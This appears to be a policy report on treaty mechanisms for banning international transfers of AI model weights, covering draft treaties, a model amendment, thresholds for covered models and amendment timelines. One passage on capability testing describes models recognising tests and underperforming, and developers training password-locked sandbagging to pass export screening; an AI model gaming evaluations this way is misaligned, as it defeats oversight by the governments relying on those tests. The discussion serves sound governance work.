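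Parties could instead promise to keep covered weights under a stated security standard. This would deal with theft, which a ban on transfers does not. By itself, the promise would allow a developer to sell weights to any foreign buyer whose servers met the standard. A developer cannot publish its weights and keep them secure, so a strict security duty would also end open releases of covered models without mentioning them, even if drafters did not intend this. To permit open releases, the text would have to end the duty when the developer publishes.

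The remaining option is a suppliers' group, in which governments agree on a list of controlled weights and on conditions for licences. Each government then applies the list through its own export law, with no treaty to ratify. Scher and colleagues mention two such arrangements as precedents for chip controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts supplies that buyers could divert to nuclear weapons programmes. During the Cold War, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) coordinated Western restrictions on exports, including semiconductors, to the Communist bloc.

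A suppliers' group could start quickly, and the US and Chinese texts already share a threshold of 10^26 training operations. But a member that licensed a forbidden sale would break no treaty, and the group would only work if it included most of the important suppliers. A group of US allies without China could coordinate licences for American models, much as the AI Diffusion Rule favoured 18 countries, but it would not affect what Chinese developers published. Governments could combine several of these options, for example by banning transfers to non-parties in a treaty and using a suppliers' group to agree on licence details.

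### What the AI draft treaties contain

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the clearest transfer ban in the AI drafts. Each party would have to prohibit developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using any AI system above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), whether civilian or military. The draft does not define "transfer", but the ban on possession would already leave nobody with such a system to transfer lawfully. The separate ban on transfer would mainly help against middlemen who arrange a transfer without holding the file.

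The most heavily trained Chinese models used about 20 times as much computation as Miotti's limit allows, going by the estimates in ChinaTalk's report on the October 2026 draft controls. If the ban on possession took effect today, anyone who had downloaded one of these models with open weights would have to delete it. The CWC requires parties to destroy the weapons they already have, but Miotti's draft has no procedure for existing models, so a state that signed it would have to create one.

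Miotti would leave transfers of models below 10^24 FLOP to national regulation. Developers and users of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow appropriate safeguards, such as information security. A company could therefore sell a model just under 10^24 FLOP to a foreign buyer if its own government's rules allowed it. Parties would also have to prepare emergency plans to stop a dangerous model from spreading. The draft's example is withdrawing API access, which would work only for hosted models.

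The much longer draft by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would ban new training above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, and would track AI chips. None of its 15 articles forbids the transfer of existing weights. According to the commentary, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these can be downloaded, and the commentary describes stopping their use as infeasible. The draft would only try to prevent large modifications.

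Article VIII of the draft comes closest to a transfer ban. It forbids parties to assist, encourage or share prohibited research, including by hosting, publishing or "providing controlled tools or chips". This research is mainly work on better AI chips and better methods for training general-purpose AI, and finished weights are neither. A model that could do AI research by itself might count as a controlled tool, but a state that relied on that reading would be taking a risk. An earlier or alternative version, *Article VIII* on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, has nearly the same list and does not mention weights either.

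Scher and colleagues also describe a six-stage plan leading up to the full agreement. In the second stage, the United States and China would tell each other every year about their most consequential AI systems, including their purpose, capabilities and hardware, but not their weights or algorithms. This protects each side's secrets from the other, but it does not stop either side from sending weights to a third country, and no stage adds a transfer ban. In a separate list of steps for today, Scher and colleagues suggest that Washington work with Beijing on standards for open-weight models that might help people make biological and other weapons of mass destruction, though they do not specify what the standards would require.

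The draft even requires some weight transfers, since developers of models trained with more than 10^22 FLOP must give the technical body copies on request, including the finished model. Inspectors may not remove storage devices or data from the training site, and other parties may not have access to a model they did not train unless its owner agrees. These rules limit what officials can do with weights but do not restrict the owner.

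The omission makes sense because the draft aims to stop training before anyone creates a model dangerous enough to need controls on its use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, if such a model already exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones. They judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of artificial superintelligence (ASI) much. Less than a year later, the US government considered two models dangerous enough, at least for cyberattacks, to cut foreigners off from them. Under the draft, a party could still send the weights of such a model to a country outside the agreement, which would be free to train it further if it had the chips. The other parties could object that Article I forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI", but they would have to argue this case by case.

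Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would pause a model's development if national AI safety institutes found its risks unacceptable. Developers above a computing threshold would have to pass audits of their information security, which accredited private firms could carry out. One reason they give for the audits is that attackers could steal weights and make the model more dangerous. The treaty would cover governments and companies, and civilian and military models. It would not ban transfers, so a developer could pass its security audit and then sell the weights abroad.

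### A model amendment

The following amendment would add a transfer ban to a treaty that only caps training. It assumes the treaty already has a technical body and an annex for numbers and standards.

> 1. "Covered weights" means the learned parameters of any model above the threshold in the Annex, and any file from which a recipient could reconstruct them. "Transfer" means any act that places a usable copy of covered weights outside a party's territory, or gives control of one to a foreign state, a foreign person or a company with a foreign majority owner. It includes sending a decryption key, publishing the weights and selling the company that holds them. "Control" means the ability to copy the weights, or to run them without the holder's consent. Hosted access and supervised work by the holder's own staff are not transfers.
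>
> 2. No party shall under any circumstances make, accept or assist a transfer of covered weights, directly or indirectly. Each party shall prevent companies and persons under its jurisdiction from doing so.
>
> 3. A party may nevertheless allow: (a) the technical body, or an evaluator it has approved, to test covered weights at a secure site, if the evaluator takes no copy away; and (b) a developer to run covered weights on servers in another party's territory, if only the developer can copy them, the site meets the security standard in the Annex, and the host party has promised not to seize or demand them.
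>
> 4. This article does not apply to weights that were public before the parties adopted it, or to versions altered within this treaty's limits on further training. Within 90 days of entry into force, each party shall declare all other covered weights that its developers have placed abroad. Within 180 days, it shall bring each copy under paragraph 3 or confirm its deletion.
>
> 5. Each party shall notify the technical body at least 14 days before using an exception, and within 36 hours of learning of a theft or a forbidden transfer. A notice shall identify the model without including its weights.

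Paragraph 2 combines the NPT's duty not to receive with the narrower CWC version of "assist". It applies to companies through their governments, as Miotti's draft does. The two time limits in paragraph 5 come from Scher and colleagues, who would require 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips and would give a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint. A developer could identify a model without revealing it by submitting a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file. Matching hashes would show that two files are identical. But changing a single number in the file would change the hash, so the method would help with honest record-keeping but not with catching smugglers.

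The amendment would treat allies more strictly than the US Diffusion Rule did. It offers no licence for sending weights to a friendly government or company, even if both countries are parties. Drafters could add one to paragraph 3, but the weights could then leak from each recipient too.

### Three test cases

Suppose a US developer wants to serve European customers from Frankfurt, and both the United States and Germany are parties. If the developer owns the data centre and meets the security standard, it can use exception 3(b) after 14 days' notice. If it rents servers from a German company, that company's engineers might be able to read the weights while the model is running. The developer would need to prevent this, either with technical protection, such as hardware that keeps the weights encrypted in memory during use, or by having its own staff guard the machines. If neither was good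 enough, the amendment would forbid the deployment, even between close allies.

Germany's promise not to seize the weights deals with wartime control, which the NPT left in dispute. Germany could still break the promise in a crisis, and returning the server would not prove that nobody had copied the weights. If Brazil had not joined the treaty, the developer could not place a copy there, even in its own data centre. It could still serve Brazilian customers from the United States, perhaps with a slight delay. The amendment seems to handle this case reasonably well, although its value depends heavily on the security standard in the Annex.

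Company sales are a harder case. If a foreign company buys all of a US developer, the purchase is a transfer under paragraph 1. The companies could avoid a violation by leaving the weights out of the sale, for example by first moving them to a separate American company that the buyer does not control, but this would probably defeat the purpose of many purchases. A foreign fund that buys 8 percent of the shares and gets no access to the servers clearly lacks control. A fund with 30 percent and two board seats might be able to demand a copy of the weights, depending on the shareholders' agreement. The amendment does not settle that case, so the Annex would need rules on voting rights and access to technical systems.

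A developer might also move its headquarters before looking for a buyer, as the Chinese start-up Manus did. The amendment would apply if the developer took covered weights with it, because a usable copy would leave the country. It would not apply to a team that emigrated without the weights and trained a similar model abroad. A treaty that capped training might prevent this, but only in member countries.

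An open release after the amendment took effect would clearly violate the treaty, since publication gives foreigners control of a copy. The developer's government would have to report the release within 36 hours of finding out and make hosting sites in its territory take the file down, although downloaded copies would remain. A release after the amendment was adopted but before it took effect would be lawful, but sites in member countries would have to stop distributing the file once the amendment took effect. Developers would therefore have slightly less reason to rush out a release than if the treaty exempted everything published before the amendment took effect.

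The amendment works badly when a developer in a non-party country publishes a model. Paragraph 2 forbids parties to accept a transfer, so they would have to stop their own companies and universities from downloading a file that the rest of the world could use freely. Researchers who wanted to study the model's dangers could download it only if the technical body had approved them as evaluators. Exempting all public files would solve this but create an easy way around the ban, because a developer could secretly pass its weights to a partner in a non-party country and download them again once the partner had published them. A better exemption would cover releases from non-party countries only if no developer from a party had supplied the weights, and the technical body would decide doubtful cases. Paragraph 4 would need a sentence adding this exemption before any government could sensibly adopt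 the text.

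## How can a treaty define which models may not be transferred?

The model amendment leaves its capability threshold to an annex, and whoever writes the annex has to choose what to measure before choosing a number. The candidates are training computation, parameter count, rank against other models, results on tests for dangerous abilities, and superiority to whatever is already public. Researchers discuss most of these measures as limits on training, where a developer has to know before it starts whether a model will exceed the threshold. A transfer ban is easier in this respect because the model already exists, so an inspector could count its parameters or test it before the weights are transferred.

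### Training computation

A developer can work out its training computation from the size of the model and the amount of data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the research group's database of models, explains the usual approximation. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. So:

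> training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens count twice if the developer trains on them twice. Active parameters are those used to process a given token, and in many recent models they are a small share of the total.

Take Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in August 2026. According to Qwen, the Alibaba team that built it, the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. The team's model card gives no number of training tokens. Assuming 30 trillion:

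> 6 × (95 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Alibaba's model was trained with about a sixth of the compute needed to reach the 10^26-operation threshold in the US rule and the Chinese draft. With the same design, Alibaba would have needed about 175 trillion training tokens to reach it. But the model easily exceeds the Chinese draft's two-trillion-parameter threshold.

Another way to estimate the same total is to multiply the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips achieve. Epoch AI puts that share at 30 to 50 percent for large runs. For example, 10,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations per second and achieve 40 percent of that would need about 50 days to train the Alibaba model. An inspector could check whether the two methods agree, but would need the developer's records for both.

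Outsiders without a developer's records can be far off when they estimate training compute. Epoch AI gives its best-documented estimates a margin of a factor of three either way, and its most speculative ones a factor of 31. In mid-2025 it counted 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. Governments do not check developers' figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on what developers report. A developer could leave some of the training out of its report, or split the work with a partner so that each reports only its own part. Honest developers might also report different totals for the same training, since some count a multiplication and an addition as one operation and Epoch counts them as two, so the annex should specify which method to use.

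### Parameters and mixture-of-experts

The Alibaba model passes only one of the two size tests because it has a mixture-of-experts design. It has layers made up of 512 small networks, called experts, and each layer uses only 11 of them for each token, so about 4 percent of the model's parameters are active at a time. Different tokens use different experts, so anyone running the model has to store them all. If every parameter were active for every token, the same training would have taken about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP and the model would have passed both tests. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is similar, with 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*.

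ChinaTalk argues that training computation understates the capability of the leading Chinese models, and that total parameters are a much better guide. This is probably right for the models of 2026. But parameter count alone doesn't measure how long a developer trained a model, so an untrained network with three trillion parameters would meet the threshold.

A limit on parameters is much easier to check than a limit on training tokens, because anyone with the model file can count the parameters in minutes, but the file does not record how many tokens the model was trained on. However, a developer can stay just under a parameter limit and might lose little by doing so.

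### Which models are over each line now

According to Epoch's data for October 2026, no released Chinese model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but four have more than two trillion parameters. These include the Alibaba model above and Qwen 3.8 Max, which is based on it.

Less is known about the American models. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be over 10^26 FLOP, though its published figures range from 3.5 to 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run, and speculatively estimates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. The leading US developers seldom disclose training computation or parameter counts, so outsiders cannot say with much confidence which models newer than these three, all from 2025, exceed either threshold. Many are probably over 10^26, since frontier training computation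 has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a central projection of about 30 notable models over 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 in its more extreme scenarios.

The two tests therefore divide the leading models largely by country. A treaty that used only the 10^26 FLOP threshold would currently restrict American developers but not Chinese ones, and the US government would be unlikely to accept that. A two-trillion-parameter threshold would cover the largest Chinese models, but inspectors would need access to the American model files to apply it fairly.

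### What a FLOP count leaves out

Training computation is only loosely related to what a model can do. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and publishes it alongside its computation estimates.

| Model, all from 2025 | Estimated training FLOP | ECI score | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes |
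| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 | No |

The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but a 10^26 test would probably have covered Grok 3 and missed two better models, one of which used about an eightieth of the computation.

One reason is post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most language models used to get about 100 times as much computation before this stage as during it. From about September 2024, developers found ways to train models to reason through problems at length. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods let developers cut computation in the earlier stage tenfold without losing performance. This allowed OpenAI to make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding, with less training compute.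 Epoch expected this to be temporary, because developers would soon apply the new methods at full scale. If so, the strongest models will again be the most heavily trained, but developers who want to stay under a compute threshold will still know how to make a more capable model with less training.

Better designs have a similar effect. Moonshot claims on its Kimi website that Kimi K3 turns computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. If that holds at larger scales, a model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP with the older design needs about 4 × 10^25 with the newer one. Scher and colleagues set their limit low partly for this reason, and partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would forbid training above a set limit. Those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

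Users can also get more out of a finished model by giving it more computing time, for instance to reason for longer or to try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing regimes that have training thresholds and found that none attaches obligations to this later computing. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including it in any measure of performance. A treaty on weights would find it hard to count this computing, because the recipient decides how much to use, perhaps years after the transfer, and the sender has no way of knowing the amount. A test of the model's abilities can account for it better, if the testers allow the model as much computing as a rich recipient could afford.

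### Rankings

A definition based on a model's rank can be applied without knowing how the developer trained the model, and it keeps up with progress automatically. But it requires a ranking that everyone accepts. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first overall in September 2026, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but put Fable 5.1 ahead on software engineering, by 167 to 164. Gaps this small are often within the margin of error. ChinaTalk notes that ranking bodies frequently disagree because they use different tests and convert results into ratings in different ways.

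The way a test is run can also change a model's rank. Qwen reported a score of 86.6 for Qwen 3.8 Max on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, which placed it second among the five models compared. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026) reported 76.0 for the open version on the same test, enough for fourth place. Qwen 3.8 Max has extra features, and the two companies used different settings, so both scores could be correct. Developers usually choose settings that make their models look strong, but under a transfer ban, a developer hoping to export would have an incentive to make its model look weak. It could submit a deliberately weakened version or keep the model off public leaderboards until after the sale.

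A model's rank is also a poor measure of its danger. A top-ten rule always covers ten models, even if all of them are harmless or the next twenty are dangerous. A company could get its older models out of the top ten by releasing several versions of a new one, unless the rules count those versions as one model.

### A line that moves with the best public model

The US Diffusion Rule tied its threshold partly to the best open-weight model, on the grounds that controls on weaker models achieve little. For cyber capabilities, such a threshold would currently cover a fairly narrow band of models. Epoch found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

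A threshold set at the level of the best open model works less well in a treaty that bans publication. The threshold rises only when someone publishes a better model, which the treaty would forbid its parties to do. It would therefore stay roughly where it was on the day the ban began, unless a better model leaked or someone in a non-party country released one.

Drafters could avoid this by counting hosted models as well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly counts models that are no more than a year behind the best. Under the Forum's definition, any model that GPT-6 Astra outperforms would stop counting as frontier once Astra had been out for a year, in about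 September 2027. That makes sense for deciding which companies deserve the most scrutiny, but a treaty that used this definition would stop restricting a model's weights a year after a better model was widely deployed, whether or not anyone had found a defence against what the restricted model can do.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

The most direct approach is to test whether a model can do the things that worry governments, such as breaking into a well-defended network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a system trained on certain kinds of data may be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general benchmarks. A size limit or an overall ranking could easily miss such a system.

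Such tests are slower and less settled than counting. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science in which rewording a prompt can change results considerably, and nobody can list every harmful use in advance. They quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability probably lacks it, but one that passes may still be harmless in practice, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping someone make a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that could convince a sceptical government, such as a randomised trial of whether novices with the model do better than novices without it.

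If the parties restrict a harmless model, its developer loses some sales, and the parties can lift the restriction later. But they cannot undo the transfer of a dangerous model they wrongly cleared. The developer could therefore bear the burden of proving that a model is safe to transfer, as Miotti and Wasil propose for AI development generally.

But a failed test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that can do this might behave well, or perform badly, only during tests. Recognising a test is not evidence of failing it deliberately. A developer who wants an export permit seems at least as likely to cause a misleading failure, since it could train the model to do badly on certain topics unless a user enters a password.

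Testers with access to a model's weights can assess it better than those who can only ask it questions. They can train it further on the dangerous task and see whether its performance jumps, which would suggest that it already had the ability. They should remove its safeguards before testing, because a recipient could do the same. A test of the hosted version, with its refusals and filters in place, would not measure what a recipient could do with the weights.

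### Altered and partly copied weights

Most models in circulation are altered versions of other models, most commonly made by fine-tuning, so the annex must define when a new file counts as an old model. Adding the computation used for fine-tuning to the original total, as the Diffusion Rule did, prevents a developer from resetting the count. But this addition is usually tiny and does not show how much the model has changed. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that the extra training needed to make a model reason at length can be very small and still improve it significantly. Epoch reports that in mid-2025, discussions of the EU's AI Act pointed towards excluding fine-tuned versions that do not "significantly modify" the original's risk. It would be safer for a treaty to presume that a version of a covered model is also covered unless its owner shows otherwise.

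Compression done well barely changes a model's abilities. NVIDIA reduced most of the Alibaba model's parameters from 16 bits to 4, which made the model about 2.5 times smaller. Its score on a set of graduate-level science questions went from 92.55 to 92.58, and its score on a harder general exam fell from 41.4 to 40.6. The number of parameters stayed the same, so a test based on parameter count would classify the compressed model correctly, while a limit on file size would not.

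A developer could avoid the parameter test without training a new model by deleting some of an existing model's parameters. Nearly all of the Alibaba model's parameters are in its experts, and removing about 90 of the 512 in each layer would bring it under two trillion. The result might be noticeably worse, or hardly worse at all if the developer removed the least useful experts and briefly retrained the rest.

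People also merge models, for example by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned versions of the same original. Merging takes almost no computation and can combine the skills of both. The merged model's total should count the computation used to train the original once, plus that used to fine-tune each version. Adding the two versions' full totals would count the original twice and could put a modest model over the threshold. If the treaty covers either version, it should also cover the merged model.

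The hardest case is a new model that starts from part of an old one. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such model, which has 250 billion parameters. Its developers copied selected weights from Solar Open 1, changed how the network handles attention and increased the number of experts from 128 to 320 before training further. When one model is a component of another, Epoch's database counts the component's training too, so developers can't leave out the earlier work. Applied strictly, this approach would count all of an old model's training toward a new model that reused only one layer.

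An exemption for models with a small share of copied weights would be easy to exploit, because a developer could lower the share by adding new experts. Even if Solar Open 2 kept all 128 of the old experts, they would make up only 40 percent of the new set. A better criterion is whether the copied part gives the new model a dangerous ability, which only testing can show. Distillation copies no weights, so it would need a separate rule.

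### A cheap screen followed by a test

Scholefield and colleagues describe training computation as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination. *Beyond Training* likewise cites researchers who find compute thresholds practical but want capability evaluations alongside them. In a transfer ban, the two steps could look like this:

> (1) Weights require screening if training the model took at least 10^24 FLOP, including the training of any model whose weights it reuses; if the model has at least 500 billion parameters; or if its developer trained it mainly on data that the technical body has listed as hazardous. (2) Weights that require screening are covered weights until the technical body clears them. The technical body shall decide within 60 days of receiving access. (3) The technical body shall test the model without safeguards, after further training on the tasks concerned,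 and with as much computing power as a well-funded recipient could use. (4) Any file that contains covered weights or was made by altering them is covered, whatever its size or format, until the technical body clears it.

The numbers are illustrative, but the first has to be low because a screen at 10^25 FLOP would have missed Kimi K2 Thinking, which outscored Grok 3. Several triggers make evasion harder, since a developer that shrinks its model to avoid the parameter limit would usually still exceed the computation limit. The Alibaba model would exceed both limits. It would be exempt under paragraph 4 of the amendment because it is public, but an unpublished successor of the same size would need clearance before release.

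Because the ban covers only transfers, the technical body would test only the models that someone wants to send abroad or publish, and it could charge the applicant for the work. Testing every model above a low screen would be unworkable, since dozens were already over 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A developer that keeps its weights at home and sells hosted access never has to apply, because its model can remain covered by the ban. Most applications would probably come from developers of open-weight models, who would bear nearly all of the cost and delay. Open models are six or seven months behind in cyber capabilities, so a 60-day review would widen the gap by about a third.

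The parties would still have to agree on what counts as failing a test. A government could accept every number in the annex and then insist that its own company's model had passed the cyber test only under unrealistic conditions. Before signing, the parties should therefore agree on the tasks, how much help testers may give the model and the success rate at which it stays covered by the treaty, and try the procedure on a few models that are already public.

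## How long have treaty amendments taken?

An amendment like the one drafted above might take from a year to several decades to become binding after governments agree on the text. Of four well-documented amendments to treaties with many parties, three took about 2, 8 and 11 years, and the fourth, agreed in 1999, is still not binding. Governments had usually spent another six or seven years negotiating before they agreed on a text.

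### From proposal to entry into force

Many treaties set out their own amendment procedures. For those that don't, Articles 39 to 41 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) provide default rules. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

A government first sends its proposed text to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's official records, which passes it on to the other parties. Under Article 40, each of them may help decide what to do about the proposal and negotiate the wording. The sponsors of a ban on weight transfers therefore couldn't exclude other parties from the talks, even those they expected to object.

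The parties then discuss the proposal at a special conference or a regular meeting. The default rules set no deadline, so this stage can last for years. It ends when the parties adopt a text. By default, a conference adopts a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present, but many arms control bodies work by consensus, which lets a single government delay the amendment.

After adoption, each government has to get approval at home. Some also have to change their laws before they can ratify, which can take longer than the vote on the treaty. The US Senate approved an amendment on the protection of nuclear material in 2008, three years after its adoption. Congress did not pass the laws needed to carry it out until June 2015, and the United States ratified it the following month.

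A government ratifies an amendment by depositing a formal document with the depositary, which counts the ratifications. The amendment takes effect once enough states have ratified it, often after a further wait of 30 or 90 days. If the text doesn't say how many are needed, every state that negotiated it must ratify, so drafters nearly always specify a number.

Even then, the amendment ordinarily binds only the states that accepted it. Suppose the United States, China and France belong to a treaty that caps training, and only the United States and China accept an amendment banning weight transfers. Those two would owe each other a duty not to send covered weights to anyone, including France. The old treaty would still apply between France and each of them, so a French developer could still publish its weights. A country that joined later would normally become a party to the amended treaty,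 but the old text would govern its relations with France.

Article 41 lets two or more parties change a treaty among themselves without a full amendment. They may do so if the treaty allows it, or if the treaty doesn't forbid it and the change neither affects the other parties' rights nor defeats the treaty's purpose. They have to notify the other parties. A legal commentary, *Article 41. Agreements to modify multilateral treaties between certain of the parties*, attributes the appeal of such agreements partly to how difficult and cumbersome it is to amend a treaty with many parties.

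The United States and China could use this route to ban transfers between themselves and invite others to follow. The route might fail if the ban took away something the original treaty had promised the other parties. For example, Scher and colleagues suggest attracting members to their proposed agreement with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If a treaty also promised those members copies of models, two parties could not cancel that promise on their own.

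### Four amendments and their dates

| Amendment | Negotiation | Adopted | Acceptances needed | Number reached | In force | Years from adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | About 6 years | 8 July 2005 | 102 of 152 | 8 April 2016 | 8 May 2016 | 10.8 |
| Doha Amendment, Kyoto Protocol | About 7 years | 8 December 2012 | 144 of 192 | 2 October 2020 | 31 December 2020 | 8.1 |
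| Kigali Amendment, Montreal Protocol | About 7 years | 15 October 2016 | 20 of 197 | 17 November 2017 | 1 January 2019 | 2.2 |
| Article VI, Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency | No clear start | 1 October 1999 | 120 of 180 | Not yet | Not in force | 27 so far |

The Kigali and Doha amendments took about the same time to negotiate. Most of the difference in their total time arose after adoption, and the number of acceptances each required explains much of it.

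The Kigali Amendment phases down hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that replaced ozone-destroying chemicals but warm the climate. The 197 parties to the Montreal Protocol took seven years to negotiate it, according to ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2016). The amendment would enter into force on 1 January 2019 if at least 20 parties had ratified it by then, according to the clause quoted in Open Climate Data's *Kigali Amendment*. UNEP's *Kigali Story* records that it reached 20 ratifications within 13 months of adoption, so the fixed start date accounted for more than half of the wait between adoption and entry into force.

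When the Kigali Amendment took effect, 65 parties had ratified it, according to IISD's *Kigali Amendment Enters into Force, Bringing Promise of Reduced Global Warming* (2019). That was a third of the total. If it had required ratification by two thirds of the parties, as the nuclear material amendment did, it would not have taken effect then.

The Kigali Amendment's changes to Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, which restrict trade in the coolants with countries outside the agreement, did not take effect in 2019 with the rest of the amendment. The United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017), the official notice of the date, leaves them out. They need 70 ratifications and do not start until 2033. The negotiators gave governments 14 more years to prepare for these changes, which are the part of the amendment most like a ban on weight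 transfers to non-parties.

The Doha Amendment needed acceptance by three quarters of the parties. It set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for 2013 to 2020 and became binding on the last day of that period. Fewer than 40 countries had taken on limits, so most of the 144 acceptances had to come from countries that had none. Those countries had little reason to oppose the amendment or to hurry. The delay mattered less in the European Union, which had already written its target into EU law.

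Low priority also seems to have slowed the amendment on nuclear material. The original convention mainly protected material during international transport. The amendment extended it to nuclear facilities and to material being used, stored or transported within a country. Experts began discussing a revision in 1999. The figure of "nearly two decades" in UN News' *New amendment on safeguarding nuclear facilities comes into force* makes sense only if it includes these earlier talks.

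In late February 2016, more than ten years after adoption, the amendment was still 11 ratifications short, according to Schneidmiller (2016), in *IAEA Chief Presses for CPPNM Amendment Entry Into Force*. All 11 arrived within seven weeks, during which Washington hosted the last of a series of Nuclear Security Summits. Mondaq's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* credits the summits with encouraging governments to cooperate. It is hard to believe that so many ratifications would have come together without the Washington summit, though some of the 11 countries were probably near the end of a long domestic process anyway.

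The amendment did not bind the 50 parties that had stayed out, Nuclear Engineering International reported when it took effect. A few countries had changed their laws early, but the new duties to notify and help one another could work fully only once the amendment was in force, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*. Similarly, a country that acted before a ban on weight transfers took effect could stop its own developers from sending weights abroad, but it could not insist that other governments report thefts or forbidden transfers.

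### An amendment still waiting after 27 years

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states are not making weapons. In 1999, its members voted to enlarge its Board of Governors from 35 seats to 43. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) lists 68 acceptances by June 2025. *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, adds Niger and Senegal. That brings the total to 70, which is 50 short of the number needed for the amendment to take effect.

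Forty-one members had accepted the amendment by the end of 2004, and only 29 more have done so in the 22 years since. About two a year have accepted it since the start of 2023, and at that rate it would take effect in about 25 years. The number of acceptances required also rises by two for every three countries that join the agency. The United States, Russia and China have not accepted the amendment.

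Unlike most treaties, the agency's statute binds every member to an amendment once two thirds have accepted it, as the IAEA's *Statute amendments* explains. This avoids the mix of old and new obligations in the French example. But a member that dislikes the change has a reason to withhold its acceptance, since it cannot simply opt out. The procedure can work, as three earlier amendments to the same article did take effect.

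On the same day in 1999, the members approved another amendment, which would let the agency budget for two years at a time instead of one. It is not in force either. Opposition is a less likely explanation here, since few governments probably feel strongly about the length of the budget period.

Four cases are too few for a useful average. They also leave out every proposal that was never adopted, so they probably make amending a treaty look easier than it is.

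### Why nobody has amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT has been in force since 1970, and its parties have never amended it. Article VIII makes amendment extremely difficult. A third of the parties must ask for a conference before the depositaries have to call one. An amendment then needs votes from a majority of all parties, about 96 states. That majority must include all five recognised nuclear powers and every other party that sat on the IAEA's Board when the depositaries circulated the proposal.

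The same states then have to ratify the amendment before it takes effect. More than 30 governments can therefore each block it twice, first by voting against it and later by not ratifying it. If the agency's Board grew to 43 seats, even more governments could do so. Even after taking effect, the amendment would bind only the parties that ratified it.

These rules make it unlikely that an amendment will ever settle the old dispute over US nuclear weapons in Europe, because the United States could block a ban on stationing them there, and Russia or China could block a text that expressly allowed it.

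The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have made some decisions at review conferences, held every five years, instead of amending the treaty. In 1995 they made it permanent without an amendment, because Article X had instructed them to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. They agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament in 2000 and a 64-point action plan in 2010. No parliament had to approve these decisions. However, the steps and the action plan are political promises, so a state that ignores them does not break the treaty as it would by ignoring an amendment.

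Such promises can still have some legal effect. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account later agreements between the parties about what it means. A conference of parties to an AI treaty could therefore agree, for instance, that a ban on transferring weights also covers sending a file that records changes to a public model's weights. It probably could not use Article 31 to read a transfer ban into a treaty that only caps training.

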